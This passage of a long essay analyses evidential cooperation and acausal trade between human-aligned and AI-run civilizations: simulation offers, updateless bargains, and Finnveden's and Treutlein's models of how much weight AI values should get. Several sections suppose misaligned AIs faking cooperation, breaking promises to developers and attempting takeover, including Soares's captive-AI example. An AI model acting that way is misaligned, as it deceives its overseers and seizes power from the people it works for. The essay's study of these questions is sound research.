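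The AI needs no unusual decision theory to respond to the offer, because if it is in a simulation, its good behaviour causes the reward. The civilization running the simulations already has a safe Earth, and the simulated AIs can do nothing for it. By the time it could give the reward, a causal decision theorist would see nothing to gain from doing so. It might give the reward anyway because some of its members committed themselves long before, as Matolcsi does in his post, or because AIs elsewhere base their predictions on whether civilizations of this kind follow through. The second motive is reciprocity, so Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade, in which parties that cannot affect one another each act on a model of what the other would do.

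Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone gives much reason to cooperate unless the players can reason about each other far better than people can today, though he doesn't think they need to fully simulate each other. One reader replied that people already predict fairly well which of their friends would cooperate. The AI's task is harder because it has to predict the behaviour of a civilization it will never meet, without the years of acquaintance that friends have. It can still draw on human writings, and Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that an AI could find it.

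Better prediction of this sort makes acausal trade easier but can make ECL harder. If you already know what the other players will do, your own choice is no longer much evidence about theirs, as with Oesterheld's postal worker. Oesterheld nonetheless treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents know enough to infer a correlation and so don't have to model each other explicitly.

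The simulators also don't have to estimate what winning AIs want in general, which ECL requires. They can observe what a particular AI wants and reward it with that, however rare its goal is. If a goal would be abhorrent to fulfil even on ten planets, Matolcsi would try to negotiate an acceptable substitute, though he admits that this might fail.

### A bargain struck before anyone knew who would win

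Updateless choice means acting on the policy you would have chosen before learning which situation you are in. A civilization that reasons this way might give its defeated AI some of what the AI values, because before the contest both sides would have had good reason to agree that the winner would do this for the loser.

Suppose that humans have a 90% chance of winning and the AI has a 10% chance, and that the value each side places on resources grows with their square root. Under the bargain, humans give the AI's values 1% of all resources if they win, and the AI gives human values half if it wins. If controlling everything is worth 1 to each side, the bargain raises the expected value from 0.90 to about 0.97 for human values and from 0.10 to about 0.16 for the AI's. If each side instead valued resources linearly, the same bargain would raise the expected value for human values from 0.90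 to 0.94 but lower the AI's from 0.10 to 0.06, so the AI would refuse. No other terms would work in the linear case, because any expected gain for one side would be an equal expected loss for the other.

The bargain doesn't require a large universe or universe-wide values, since someone who cares only about her own planet can want insurance against losing it. The bargain also gives the defeated AI a claim, even if no other agent shares its goal. The AI that wanted no AI ever to be in charge could expect little from ECL, but updateless humans would have good reason to honour its wish, because it would have handed back any power it won.

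The bargain is weak because the winner has to honour it after learning that it won. If the humans win, they give up 1% to honour a deal whose other outcome they know didn't happen. An agent that chooses by its present evidence would keep the 1%, unless keeping it were evidence that other agents are acting in ways it wouldn't want. Under ECL, the AIs that might return the favour exist and are making their own choices. This difference is less clear in a large enough world, where the same contest will have gone the other way somewhere.

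How much ignorance the bargain assumes also matters. Before the contest, each side knows its own values but not who will win, and it can expect to benefit from a policy of sharing. A bargain could assume more ignorance, with an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will want human flourishing or crystals. Such an agent would want to provide for both, but an AI that already knows it wants crystals gets no more of them by reasoning as though it didn't know. It would share on these grounds only if it reasoned updatelessly from the start or had adopted the policy while sharing still looked beneficial. Because the two sides never make an actual agreement, each also needs grounds for thinking that the other's policy depends on its own. Updateless reasoning settles which standpoint an agent chooses from, but the link between the two agents' choices has to come from correlation or prediction.

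### Concern for the AI itself

A civilization might also give the AI something out of kindness. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that we should give some weight to what other agents want, even when we don't value it and they can do nothing for us. (Clippy is a nickname for the AI that maximizes paperclips.) He thinks we should not kill or enslave such agents, and should treat them with respect and help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so. He doesn't think this requires adopting their preferences, and he rejects the view that only satisfying preferences matters, partly because of what it implies about paperclip maximizers and sadists.

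Carlsmith imagines a liberal society in which a group of kind, law-abiding people spend their own money on paperclips and fill their garages with boxes of them. Most liberals would say that this is their own business. He uses the example to separate the fear that misaligned AIs will kill and rob people from the fear that they will fill the future with worthless things. An AI that kills and steals is an aggressor, so self-defence can permit actions against it that would otherwise be wrong, but an AI that merely wants to use its own resources for worthless things has committed no such aggression.

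Someone can act out of concern for an AI without promoting its goal. Keeping the AI running in comfortable conditions might be good for it even if this produces none of the crystals it wants. Anyone acting from concern therefore has to know whether the AI has experiences or other interests that matter morally, and whether those interests include getting what it wants. ECL doesn't depend on either question. An AI with no inner life could be worth cooperating with if it controls galaxies and its decisions are correlated with ours.

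One might also value what an AI would do with its resources. In an earlier post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano observes that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes him, suggests that the opposing view, that a future run by unaligned AIs would be nearly worthless, often comes from stereotyping them as paperclip maximizers. Its evidence includes a Twitter poll, which can tell us about people's intuitions but not about what AIs will want. If some misaligned AIs would create things that humans also value, the civilization would sacrifice less by giving them resources and would need less in return.

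### Soares's objection

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people expect too much generosity from AIs with sophisticated decision theories. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when this gets it more paperclips. Soares compares a naive human partner to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move is the same whatever you do, so in a one-off encounter you do better by defecting.

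Suppose humans hold a misaligned AI captive and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. If they release it on a hunch that it will keep the deal, it has no reason to do so, because they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same. It has a reason only if their decision depends on what it will actually do later, which requires them to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from a good imitation. Soares suspects that people who could do that could build an aligned AI instead.

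This is a strong objection to deals in which the AI does its part after it has gained power. In Redwood Research's deals, the AI helps first and humans compensate it later. An AI may still fake its help, and Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI with a great deal to gain will probably ignore the offer and try to take over. Its proposal therefore concentrates on early AIs. The objection also applies to an updateless bargain if humans can't tell what the AI would have done if it had won. A civilization with centuries to study a captive AI is much better placed to find out than people deciding whether to release it. The objection doesn't affect moral concern, which doesn't depend on getting anything in return.

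Soares also argues against using simulations to extract half the universe from an AI, or threatening simulated AIs with harm. Matolcsi agrees on both points, but he asks for only one planet and offers ten. When a commenter raised a version closer to this, Soares gave several more reasons for doubt, including that the outcome on Earth may be almost settled already. If victory would take 75 coin flips all landing the right way, he estimates that the survivors couldn't secure even one star for the losers by giving up everything they had. The odds against success would then be about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> to one, and by the rule above the simulators would have to give at least that many planets to save one. Matolcsi replies that the relevant odds are those for civilizations roughly like ours, which might have diverged from us two centuries ago, and he doesn't think those odds are nearly so bad.

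Another of Soares's doubts is more damaging to ECL than to simulation offers. He points out that misaligned AIs won't all want paperclips, so the survivors would have to guess which goals to serve and divide what they give among many goals. A civilization acting on ECL has to guess in this way, whereas simulators can look at what each AI wants.

ECL, like Soares's argument, requires the AI to expect to get more of what it wants. It doesn't require anyone to tell honest AIs from treacherous ones, because the civilization isn't releasing an AI or relying on its word. But the rock has a counterpart here. Suppose that human-aligned civilizations would give a thousandth of their galaxies to AI values out of kindness, whatever AIs do. Then an AI's choice about whether to give something to human-like values is no evidence about that thousandth, and the AI has no ECL reason to give. AIs have such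 a reason only if at least part of what the human-aligned civilizations give is correlated with what AIs give.

### An AI that broke its promise

Suppose developers promise an AI a millionth of whatever their civilization comes to control if it reports security flaws and doesn't try to take power. The AI agrees and reports a few flaws, but then tries to take over and fails before hurting anyone. It wants crystals everywhere, and the civilization later concludes that a fifth of the cooperating AIs in power elsewhere want the same thing.

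The AI broke its promise, so it has no right to the millionth, though the developers might give it a little for the flaws it did report. It also hasn't met the terms of a simulation offer, which rewards an AI for how it treats humans after taking over. The civilization could find out what the AI would have done by running a copy of it in a simulated world where its bid succeeds. If the copy keeps everything, there was no updateless bargain to honour either. The broken promise already suggests this, because an AI that does whatever looks best from its present position would be likely to break it. Moral concern is a reason to treat the AI decently, and perhaps to give it a few crystals, since they would take few resources. The AI was an aggressor, but self-defence no longer justifies harming it now that it is captive.

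Under ECL, crystals could still get far more than the AI was promised. Suppose the civilization devotes a ten-thousandth of its resources to the values of AIs elsewhere and divides this according to how common each goal is among the cooperators. Crystals then get a fifty-thousandth of its resources, which is twenty times the promised amount, whether or not the captive AI kept its word. How this affects an AI's incentives depends on how much more it would have received for keeping the promise. The civilization can't sensibly refuse to serve the goals of all treacherous AIs, since many AIs in power elsewhere presumably got there by deception. But it should treat the betrayal as evidence about other AIs that want crystals. If they tend to abandon cooperation when it no longer benefits them, fewer of them may be cooperating elsewhere than the civilization thought, and the share for crystals should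 fall.

If an AI kept its promise but wanted something no other AI wants, the civilization would owe it the full millionth, but ECL would add nothing for its goal.

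## How much weight AI values would get

The share of its resources that this civilization devoted to AI values, one ten-thousandth, was an arbitrary figure. To estimate the share using ECL, we would need to know how strongly the civilization's choices correlate with those of civilizations that have different values, and how much a gift benefits the recipient compared with what the giver loses. Nobody knows either, but simple models show how the share depends on both.

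### Help for a random civilization

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how large x must be before you should choose to benefit your own universe-wide values by x units rather than the values of a randomly chosen distant civilization by 1 unit. He has in mind people who could work either on aligning AI with their own values or on making misaligned AI treat distant civilizations better.

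Suppose first that you ignore ECL. Let v(i) be the overlap between your values and those of civilization i. It is 1 if you care as much about benefits to that civilization's values as about equal benefits to your own, and 0 if you don't care about them. Let f be the average overlap across all civilizations. A benefit of 1 unit to a random civilization's values is then worth f to you, so you should favour your own values if x is greater than f.

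To bring in ECL, let c(i) be your acausal influence over civilization i. Finnveden assumes that the others also choose between x units for their own values and 1 unit for a random civilization. If you favour your own values, each civilization becomes more likely by c(i) to favour its own, which is worth x × v(i) to you. If you help a random civilization, each of the others becomes more likely by c(i) to do the same, which is worth f to you. Your own act is only one among a vast number, so you can ignore it. Writing Σ for a sum over all civilizations, you should favour your own values if

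x × Σ c(i)v(i) > f × Σ c(i).

ECL therefore raises the weight you should put on a random civilization's values from f to f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i). The multiplier is your total influence divided by the part of that influence that falls on values you share.

Two averages make this easier to estimate. Let a be your average influence over other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with yours, which is Σ c(i)v(i) / Σ v(i). Let b be the average weighted by lack of overlap, Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ (1 − v(i)). With N civilizations, Σ v(i) is Nf and Σ (1 − v(i)) is N(1 − f), so your total influence is N × (af + b(1 − f)), of which Naf falls on shared values. Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier

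1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f,

and multiplying this by f gives the new weight, f + (b/a) × (1 − f). The term f is how much you cared anyway, and the rest is what ECL adds. This is the same condition as in Chi and Aldred's toy model with money, where the share of like-minded agents s corresponds to f, the influence ratio r to b/a, and the gain factor G to 1/x.

Finnveden then puts in numbers he calls "pretty wild guesses". He gives a one-third chance that his values turn out fairly simple, such as a form of utilitarianism that cares only about pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them if so. If his values turn out to be complex, he guesses that he would care about benefits to other evolved civilizations 10% as much as about benefits to his own. This makes f about 18%. He says he is fairly clueless about b/a and sets it at one third. The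 multiplier is then about 2.5, which raises the weight on a random civilization's values from 18% to about 45%.

Finnveden expects that with more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. He says this range depends on his sense that we would care a little about alien values even without ECL. The table shows why, using his guess for b/a and a lower value.

| Weight without ECL (f) | Weight with ECL if b/a is 1/3 | Multiplier | Weight with ECL if b/a is 1/10 | Multiplier |
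|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (simple values) | 56% | 1.7 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 18% (Finnveden's average) | 45% | 2.5 | 26% | 1.5 |
| 10% (complex values) | 40% | 4 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 34% | 34 | 11% | 11 |

As f shrinks, the new weight falls towards b/a. The multiplier grows without limit only because it divides that weight by a number approaching zero. If b/a is one third, someone who shares hardly anything with other civilizations should still care about their values a third as much as about her own.

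Most of the uncertainty is therefore about b/a, and there is little evidence about its value. One of the two discussions of it that Finnveden cites is a blog post presenting wagers in favour of ECL. A reader objected that the relevant wager supports acting as if you correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of you, but that these agents may still share your values. If they do, the wager gives you no reason to do anything but pursue those values. DiGiovanni thinks b/a is plausibly low. If it were one fiftieth, for example, the multiplier at Finnveden's f would be only 1.1.

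Finnveden also admits that the assumption that everyone faces the same choice is a bit shaky. This weakness matters less than it might seem, because a civilization that faces no analogous choice has a c(i) of zero and drops out of both sums. Civilizations that care only about their own surroundings drop out in the same way.

### Why adding AIs changes this estimate so little

These figures leave out misaligned AIs. Finnveden sets our influence over them to zero and estimates f and b/a only for evolved civilizations. He argues that including AIs would at most double the value of help that benefits distant civilizations in general. He doesn't think AI-run civilizations greatly outnumber, in expectation, those whose values come from an evolved species, and he finds the case for correlation with the AI-run ones weaker.

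If AI-run civilizations are no more numerous than the others, and our average influence over them is no greater, then including them in the formula can at most double Σ c(i), our total influence. It can't reduce Σ c(i)v(i), the influence over values we share. For example, if they are exactly as numerous, we share none of their values, and our influence over each of them is 0.1a, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to about 3.1.

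Finnveden's limit doesn't imply that AI values should get little weight, because it applies only to help spread over civilizations of every kind. He thinks ECL with distant AIs might still be important. Someone deciding whether to make crystals needs to know what happens when help goes to AI values in particular. She also has to consider whether the AIs would find the exchange worthwhile, because otherwise they won't give anything in return.

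### When both sides gain

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* derives a condition for two groups with different values to gain from cooperating. The condition applies directly to human-aligned and AI-run civilizations.

Suppose there are n<sub>H</sub> human-aligned civilizations and n<sub>A</sub> AI-run ones, and that neither group cares about the other's values for their own sake. Let c<sub>HA</sub> be a human-aligned civilization's influence over each AI-run one, and c<sub>HH</sub> its influence over each other human-aligned one. Let c<sub>AH</sub> be an AI-run civilization's influence over each human-aligned one, and c<sub>AA</sub> its influence over each other AI-run one. When an AI-run civilization gives up a unit of what it values, human-like values gain g units. When a human-aligned civilization gives up a unit, AI values gain g′ units.

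If a human-aligned civilization decides to give up one unit, it should expect n<sub>A</sub> × c<sub>HA</sub> more AI-run civilizations to do the same, each of which brings human-like values g units. It should also expect n<sub>H</sub> × c<sub>HH</sub> more human-aligned civilizations to give, and human-like values lose a unit in each of those. Human-like values come out ahead if

g × n<sub>A</sub> × c<sub>HA</sub> > n<sub>H</sub> × c<sub>HH</sub>.

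By the same reasoning, AI values come out ahead if

g′ × n<sub>H</sub> × c<sub>AH</sub> > n<sub>A</sub> × c<sub>AA</sub>.

Both must hold. Multiplying the left sides together and the right sides together, n<sub>H</sub> and n<sub>A</sub> appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

g × g′ > (c<sub>HH</sub> × c<sub>AA</sub>) / (c<sub>HA</sub> × c<sub>AH</sub>).

The size of the gifts cancels too. If each AI-run civilization gives up k units instead of one, human-like values receive k times as much and AI values lose k times as much, so k appears once on each side of the product. Conversely, if the product condition holds, there is some k at which both groups gain. This k must be larger than n<sub>H</sub>c<sub>HH</sub> / (g n<sub>A</sub>c<sub>HA</sub>) for human-like values to gain, and smaller than g′n<sub>H</sub>c<sub>AH</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub>c<sub>AA</sub>) for AI values to gain. The product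 condition guarantees that the lower limit is below the upper one.

The condition also doesn't require comparing the value of a happy life with the value of a crystal. If we measured AI values in units half as large, g would halve and g′ would double, so their product would stay the same.

If each group's influence over the other is a tenth of its influence over its own kind, the condition requires the product g × g′ to exceed 10 × 10, or 100. In a draft of his post on the implications of ECL, Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He was comparing humans who disagree about whether to focus on reducing suffering, so the figure for AIs could well be lower. Suppose that either side can give up 1% of its resources, losing 1% of what it values, and that this achieves 20% of what the receiver wants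 from that civilization. Then g and g′ are both 20, and their product is 400, so the exchange meets the condition. If cross-group influence were a thirtieth of within-group influence, the product would have to exceed 900, and the same exchange would fail.

These numbers are invented. We can also apply the condition to the earlier example with energy and matter, in which each side gives up a resource worth 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. There, g and g′ are both 9, and their product is 81. Both sides had seemed to gain 80%, but at a correlation ratio of one tenth, neither could gain without the other losing.

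Only one side needs a very good opportunity to benefit the other's values. Suppose human-aligned civilizations can offer AI values nothing better than a plain transfer of resources, so that g′ is 1. The exchange still passes a threshold of 100 if AI-run civilizations can benefit human-like values by more than 100 units for every unit they give up. They might do this by leaving a solar system to the species that built them, if enough human-aligned civilizations care about such species.

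### How large the gift would be

If the product condition holds, some exchange benefits both groups, but g and g′ usually depend on how much each side gives. Suppose there are square-root returns within each civilization. A civilization that gives away 1% of its resources loses about 0.5% of its value, and the gift achieves 10% of what the receiver could get from the whole civilization, so g is about 20. Giving away 0.01% makes g about 200. A small enough gift therefore raises g above any threshold, and weaker correlation makes the best gift smaller but never zero.

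The next table gives the best gift for different correlation ratios. This illustrative calculation assumes that human-aligned and AI-run civilizations are equally numerous and have the same resources and returns. It uses the square-root and logarithmic returns from Treutlein's examples. In the logarithmic case, each civilization has a billion times the resources at which value begins.

| Cross-group influence relative to within-group influence | Best gift, square-root returns | Gain to each side | Best gift, logarithmic returns | Gain to each side |
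|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 8% |
| 1/30 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 3% | 3% |

The square-root columns show Treutlein's double decrease again, because weak correlation has the same effect as rarity. With linear returns, the best gift is zero in every row below the top one. At a ratio of one tenth, AI values could get nothing, a hundredth or nearly a tenth of a human-aligned civilization's resources, depending on how quickly its returns diminish. To settle this, we would need to know more about the values themselves as well as estimate the correlation better.

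### Treutlein's bargaining model

In the table, both sides are in the same position, so equal shares are a natural choice. In other cases, many exchanges might benefit both groups, some better for human-like values and others better for AI values. Each civilization must choose one without discussing it with anyone.

Treutlein therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. He argues that cooperators need some way to choose a compromise, and that others are likely to find the same solution if it follows from simple, appealing principles. Such a solution would be a Schelling point, an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out.

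In his model, each player is a civilization in a separate part of the universe. Each has a type, which consists of its values and what it can do for other values. A civilization knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the types of others, so this is a game of incomplete information. Each civilization uses those probabilities to weigh what it would gain and lose from a compromise.

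Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution for choosing among the compromises. It is the outcome that maximizes the product of all the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what everyone gets without a compromise. With incomplete information, each type's gain is raised to the power of that type's prior probability, so common types count for more.

In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and linear values, while Bob has 5 units and values with diminishing returns. Each player's spending on Bob's values gives him the square root of twice the amount that player spends, and the two results are added. Without a compromise, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, so Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets about 3.85.

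So only one side needs to have diminishing returns for both to gain. A human-aligned civilization of total utilitarians could benefit from an exchange with AIs that want a few crystals everywhere, and an AI with linear values could benefit from an exchange with humans who want some art in every region. But the example with Alice assumes that both players can rely on the compromise. If their influence over each other were a tenth of their influence over their own kind, the product condition would rule out any exchange in which Alice gives more than about 0.02% of her resources.

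Oesterheld had suggested another compromise, in which everyone puts the different values on a common scale, for example by equalizing how much they vary across outcomes, and then maximizes their sum. Treutlein gives a two-player game in which this leaves one player worse off than no compromise would, so she has no reason to take part. He still keeps the goal of maximizing a sum. He proves that, under mild conditions, when each civilization makes a separate contribution to everyone's values, the cooperators can exhaust the gains from trade only if they all use the same weights in that sum. For example, if human-aligned civilizations treated a crystal as worth a thousandth of a happy life and AI-run ones treated it as worth a hundredth, both groups could still do better by adjusting what they contribute.

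Game theorists usually test whether players would keep to a solution by checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own action. In Treutlein's model, Nash equilibrium leads everyone to serve only their own values, because it treats the other players' actions as fixed. To test whether evidential reasoners would keep to the Nash solution, he therefore uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a set of shared beliefs about what everyone will do, in which the probability of others' actions may depend on one's own. Every action a player might take must be at least as good for her as the alternatives, given what each would indicate about the others' actions.

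Treutlein illustrates this with two equally common types. Cooperating produces 2 units for each type, while defecting produces 3 for one's own type and nothing for the other. Players of the same type always act alike. With one other player, cooperating has an expected value of at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so nobody cooperates. With ten other players, cooperating is worth 22 if it indicates that everyone cooperates, and defecting is worth 18 if it indicates that everyone defects, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

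Treutlein proves that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point, where everyone serves only their own values. The Nash solution is one such outcome, but the result doesn't single out any particular division between human and AI values. It also doesn't show that the required beliefs are justified. In the example with ten others, cooperation is rational because each player believes that choices to cooperate or defect are correlated across types, and the model takes that belief as given.

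### Who might be left out

Bargaining models assume that either everyone agrees or nobody cooperates. In ECL, some cooperators could settle on a compromise that excludes the rest. Treutlein gives an example with three players who each get 3 if they serve only themselves. Players 1 and 2 can do a lot for each other and for player 3, but player 3 can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

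AI values could be in player 3's position. Suppose human-aligned civilizations and evolved aliens have much to offer each other, while AIs want things both could easily provide but have little to offer in return. A compromise that included AI values on the Nash solution's terms would then be unstable, since the other two would do better by compromising only with each other. Treutlein shows that a stable outcome always exists in games of this kind if, when a group breaks away, the remaining players respond with sensible compromises of their own instead of threats. In his example, one such outcome gives 5 each to players 1 and 2 and leaves player 3 with the 3 it started with.

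A compromise between some groups can also harm others. Finnveden gives a game in which two players, here called Ian and Jane, each have a button that takes $1 from whoever presses it and $1 from a third player, Kim, and gives $3 to the other button-holder. If Ian and Jane both press, they gain $2 each and Kim loses $2. Kim can also give up $1 to bring Ian and Jane $1 each. But if all three cooperate, their combined gain is only $3, which isn't enough to give Ian and Jane the $2 each they can get on their own and also make up Kim's loss. Kim would prefer that nobody cooperated, so the fact that her cooperation is evidence of theirs gives her no reason to take part. An AI whose values suffer when human-aligned civilizations cooperate with aliens would be in the same position. At best, it could hope that giving something would be evidence of some compensation.

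### When the sides differ in power or opportunity

Human-aligned and AI-run civilizations will rarely face the same choice. One might be deciding whether to make crystals while the other decides whether to spare a planet, and it is hard to say what makes these choices analogous. Finnveden proposes treating the choice of a decision procedure as the action. Under this procedure, you look for a policy that gives every participant a part and that each expects to be better for its own values than ignoring the others. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be easy for others to find. You then do your part. An AI that follows the same procedure has taken the same action as you at the abstract level, even if its part is completely different.

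In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure has Bob transfer $2.33, Alice expects to gain half of $2.33, less the $1 she pays, or about 17 cents. Bob expects to gain half of $5, less the $2.33 he transfers, also about 17 cents. Other transfers would work too, but Finnveden thinks equal gains are the most natural choice.

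In a second example, paperclip maximizers live where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, while staple maximizers live where both cost $6. The paperclip maximizers can make six staples for each paperclip they give up, and the staple maximizers can make one paperclip for each staple they give up, so g × g′ is 6. If there were one of each and their influence over each other were 10 percentage points, g × g′ would have to exceed 100, so they couldn't trade. If there are huge numbers of both, and each agent also has an influence of 20 points over its own kind, g × g′ only has to exceed 4, so they can trade.

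If one group is much larger or richer, this affects the terms of the exchange but not whether it is possible. In the earlier case where g and g′ are 20 and cross-group influence is a tenth of within-group influence, two equally numerous groups both gain as long as an AI-run civilization gives up between half and twice as much as a human-aligned one. If AI-run civilizations are ten times as common, each should give up between a twentieth and a fifth as much, which keeps the groups' totals in the same proportion. This assumes that returns don't diminish as a group gives more. If nearly all civilizations were AI-run, human-aligned ones might not have enough to offer to make a large exchange worthwhile.

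The two groups' numbers cancel out only if both groups agree on them. Finnveden points out that each group may reasonably treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Suppose human-aligned civilizations think they outnumber AI-run ones three to one, and AI-run ones think the reverse. Each group then expects to receive only a third as much, relative to what its own kind gives up, as it would if the numbers were equal. This makes the threshold for g × g′ nine times higher. In the example, it rises from 100 to 900, the same increase as if the correlation ratio had fallen from a tenth to a thirtieth.

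The influence terms are also beliefs, which may differ between the two groups. A human who accepts EDT might think that few other humans do but that many AIs will, and conclude that her choice is better evidence about the average AI than about the average human. Her ratio of cross-group to within-group influence would then be above 1. But AIs that agreed with her about humans would doubt that their choices were evidence about most humans, so their ratio would be low. Finnveden expects the product of the two ratios to stay below 1 in any reasonable case, though he has no proof. A human-aligned civilization therefore can't make an exchange worthwhile just by convincing itself that it correlates strongly with AIs, because the exchange also depends on how strongly the AIs think they correlate with it.

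Finnveden's calculation also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each group knows the other's options and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, but expects fair terms to be harder to find. Treutlein likewise assumes that all players share the same probabilities, and says that relaxing this assumption could reduce the gains or break his analysis completely.

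## Whether shared reasoning makes agents with different values correlate

We have so far assumed that your decision to help other values is evidence about what agents with different values will decide, and not only about what agents who share your values will decide. The exchange between human-aligned and AI-run civilizations depends on this assumption.

Finnveden discusses this claim using two groups of people who care about the long-term future. Upside-focused people mostly want to bring about a great deal of good, and downside-focused people mostly want to prevent very bad outcomes, such as vast suffering. Suppose an upside-focused person acts to benefit downside-focused values. Her choice may be evidence that distant upside-focused people will do the same, and also that distant downside-focused people will benefit her values. She needs to compare how strong the evidence is in each case.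 If it is equally strong, Finnveden thinks each group should be as inclined to benefit the other's values as its own.

You can test your view by imagining that you learn what another agent decided. Oesterheld supposes you think about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that one randomly chosen agent does. Most people would raise their estimate a little. If you learned instead that one AI that wants crystals has cooperated with human-like values, you might raise your estimate for other crystal AIs from 0.1% to 0.2%, and your estimate for human-aligned civilizations from 0.1% to 0.11%. That would mean you think an agent's decision is a tenth as strong as evidence about agents with different values as it is about agents with the same values.

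### Why values might make little difference

Oesterheld is sceptical of the view, held by some people, that their decisions correlate only with those of very close copies, who would want the same things and so have nothing to offer them in an exchange. He argues that a decision theory leaves most of an agent's mind open. An agent that follows EDT can estimate probabilities in many ways and want almost anything, so a utilitarian and an AI that wants crystals could both follow it. He admits that firm conclusions are hard to draw without an agreed formal theory of decision, or of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

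ECL requires this independence of rationality and values, since agents who all wanted the same things would have nothing to trade. But independence in Oesterheld's sense only means that any combination is possible, however rare it may be. A person of any height can speak any language, yet height and language are correlated across the world's population. Similarly, agents with a certain goal might usually reason in a certain way, even though they could reason differently.

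Finnveden argues more directly that the case for ECL is much the same whatever your values are. An upside-focused person and a downside-focused person can follow the same steps with their values swapped, and no step seems to depend on which values they hold. Either person's decision should therefore be about as much evidence of how upside-focused people act as of how downside-focused people act. He adds that people in both groups have in fact thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes the argument more robust in their case.

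Agents with different values may follow the same steps of reasoning with different inputs. Someone whose values have steeply diminishing returns in each region has a lot to gain from an exchange, while a total utilitarian who does the same calculation may find that she gains nothing. They can then reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Finnveden's proposal to treat the choice of a procedure as the action helps with this, since both might adopt a procedure that requires much of one and little of the other. Even so, an agent that expects to gain little from the procedure has less reason to adopt it.

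Functional decision theory might avoid these questions of degree if you and a distant AI, in both running the ECL argument, are running one procedure, because your choice would then settle its output for both of you. DiGiovanni objects that regarding yourself as an algorithm, over and above the particular person you are, is a substantive claim that needs defending. *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, by the blogger jessicata (2026), goes further and argues that functional decision theory is ill-defined, because it requires facts about what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does return, and there are no such facts. Her criticism concerns the theory as a whole and doesn't mention evidential reasoners. They don't need such facts, but they still have to judge how likely the AI is to give if they give.

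Finnveden thinks his actions are somewhat weaker evidence about people who don't share his values than about people who do, though not hugely weaker. His figure of at least 10% is an average over his uncertainty, and he concludes from it that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own.

Someone can arrive at an average of this kind while thinking that agents with different values probably don't correlate at all. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the view that values make no difference to how strongly agents correlate, and a 90% chance to the view that agents with different values don't correlate. If her influence over people who share her values is the same on both views, her expected influence over those who don't is also 10% as large. She can use this average to calculate her expected gain from cooperating, because the gain is proportional to her expected influence,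 but she should still think that cooperating will probably gain her nothing.

The people Finnveden compared belong to one species, and those who write about ECL have mostly read the same papers and argued with one another. Some of the similarity in how they think about ECL may come from this shared background, which distant AIs lack.

### Why shared values might matter a great deal

Finnveden also gives an argument against his own view. Most of what you know about how people in general respond to the case for ECL comes from seeing what other people decide, so your own decision adds little. But it may add a lot to what you know about people who are especially similar to you and in especially similar situations, and having the same values could be part of that similarity.

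Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this. If k of the n members of a class you have observed did something, the rule estimates the probability that the next member will do it as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose you have never seen anyone with your values and outlook decide whether to cooperate. Your own choice is then the first observation of that class, and the estimate becomes 2/3 if you cooperate and 1/3 if you defect, a difference of 1/3. If you have also seen 27 people from the general population decide, your choice is the 28th observation of that larger class and makes a difference of only 1/30. Your influence over people in general is then a tenth of your influence over people with your outlook.

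If you hadn't seen anyone decide, the two differences would be equal. Nobody has observed what distant AIs do about ECL, so the result under this rule depends entirely on whether you put yourself in a class that includes them. You will if you think of yourself as "a reasoner considering ECL" but not if you think of yourself as "a human considering ECL", and Laplace's rule doesn't determine which description to use.

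DiGiovanni thinks agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, and he considers this a key reason to doubt that ECL can guide action, at least for humans and early AIs and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He bases this view on a model of decision-making that he sketches. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists his post under December 2025, but he wrote it some time earlier. In a note accompanying a link to the post, he says that it basically holds up, though he doesn't consider the topic especially important.

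Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for much the same conclusion and describes DiGiovanni's version as better. ("Cause prio" means cause prioritization, or choosing which problems to work on.) Buhler accepts that people should in theory cooperate as ECL recommends, but denies that this should change what they do. He also warns that he overstates his confidence and no longer agrees with everything he wrote.

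He calls two agents decision-entangled if one agent's decision is evidence that the other makes the corresponding decision. In his view, entangled agents must use compatible decision theories, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs from the same evidence, and have received compatible evidence. He thinks all of these conditions are met together less often than people assume. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of her on different days may not be entangled.

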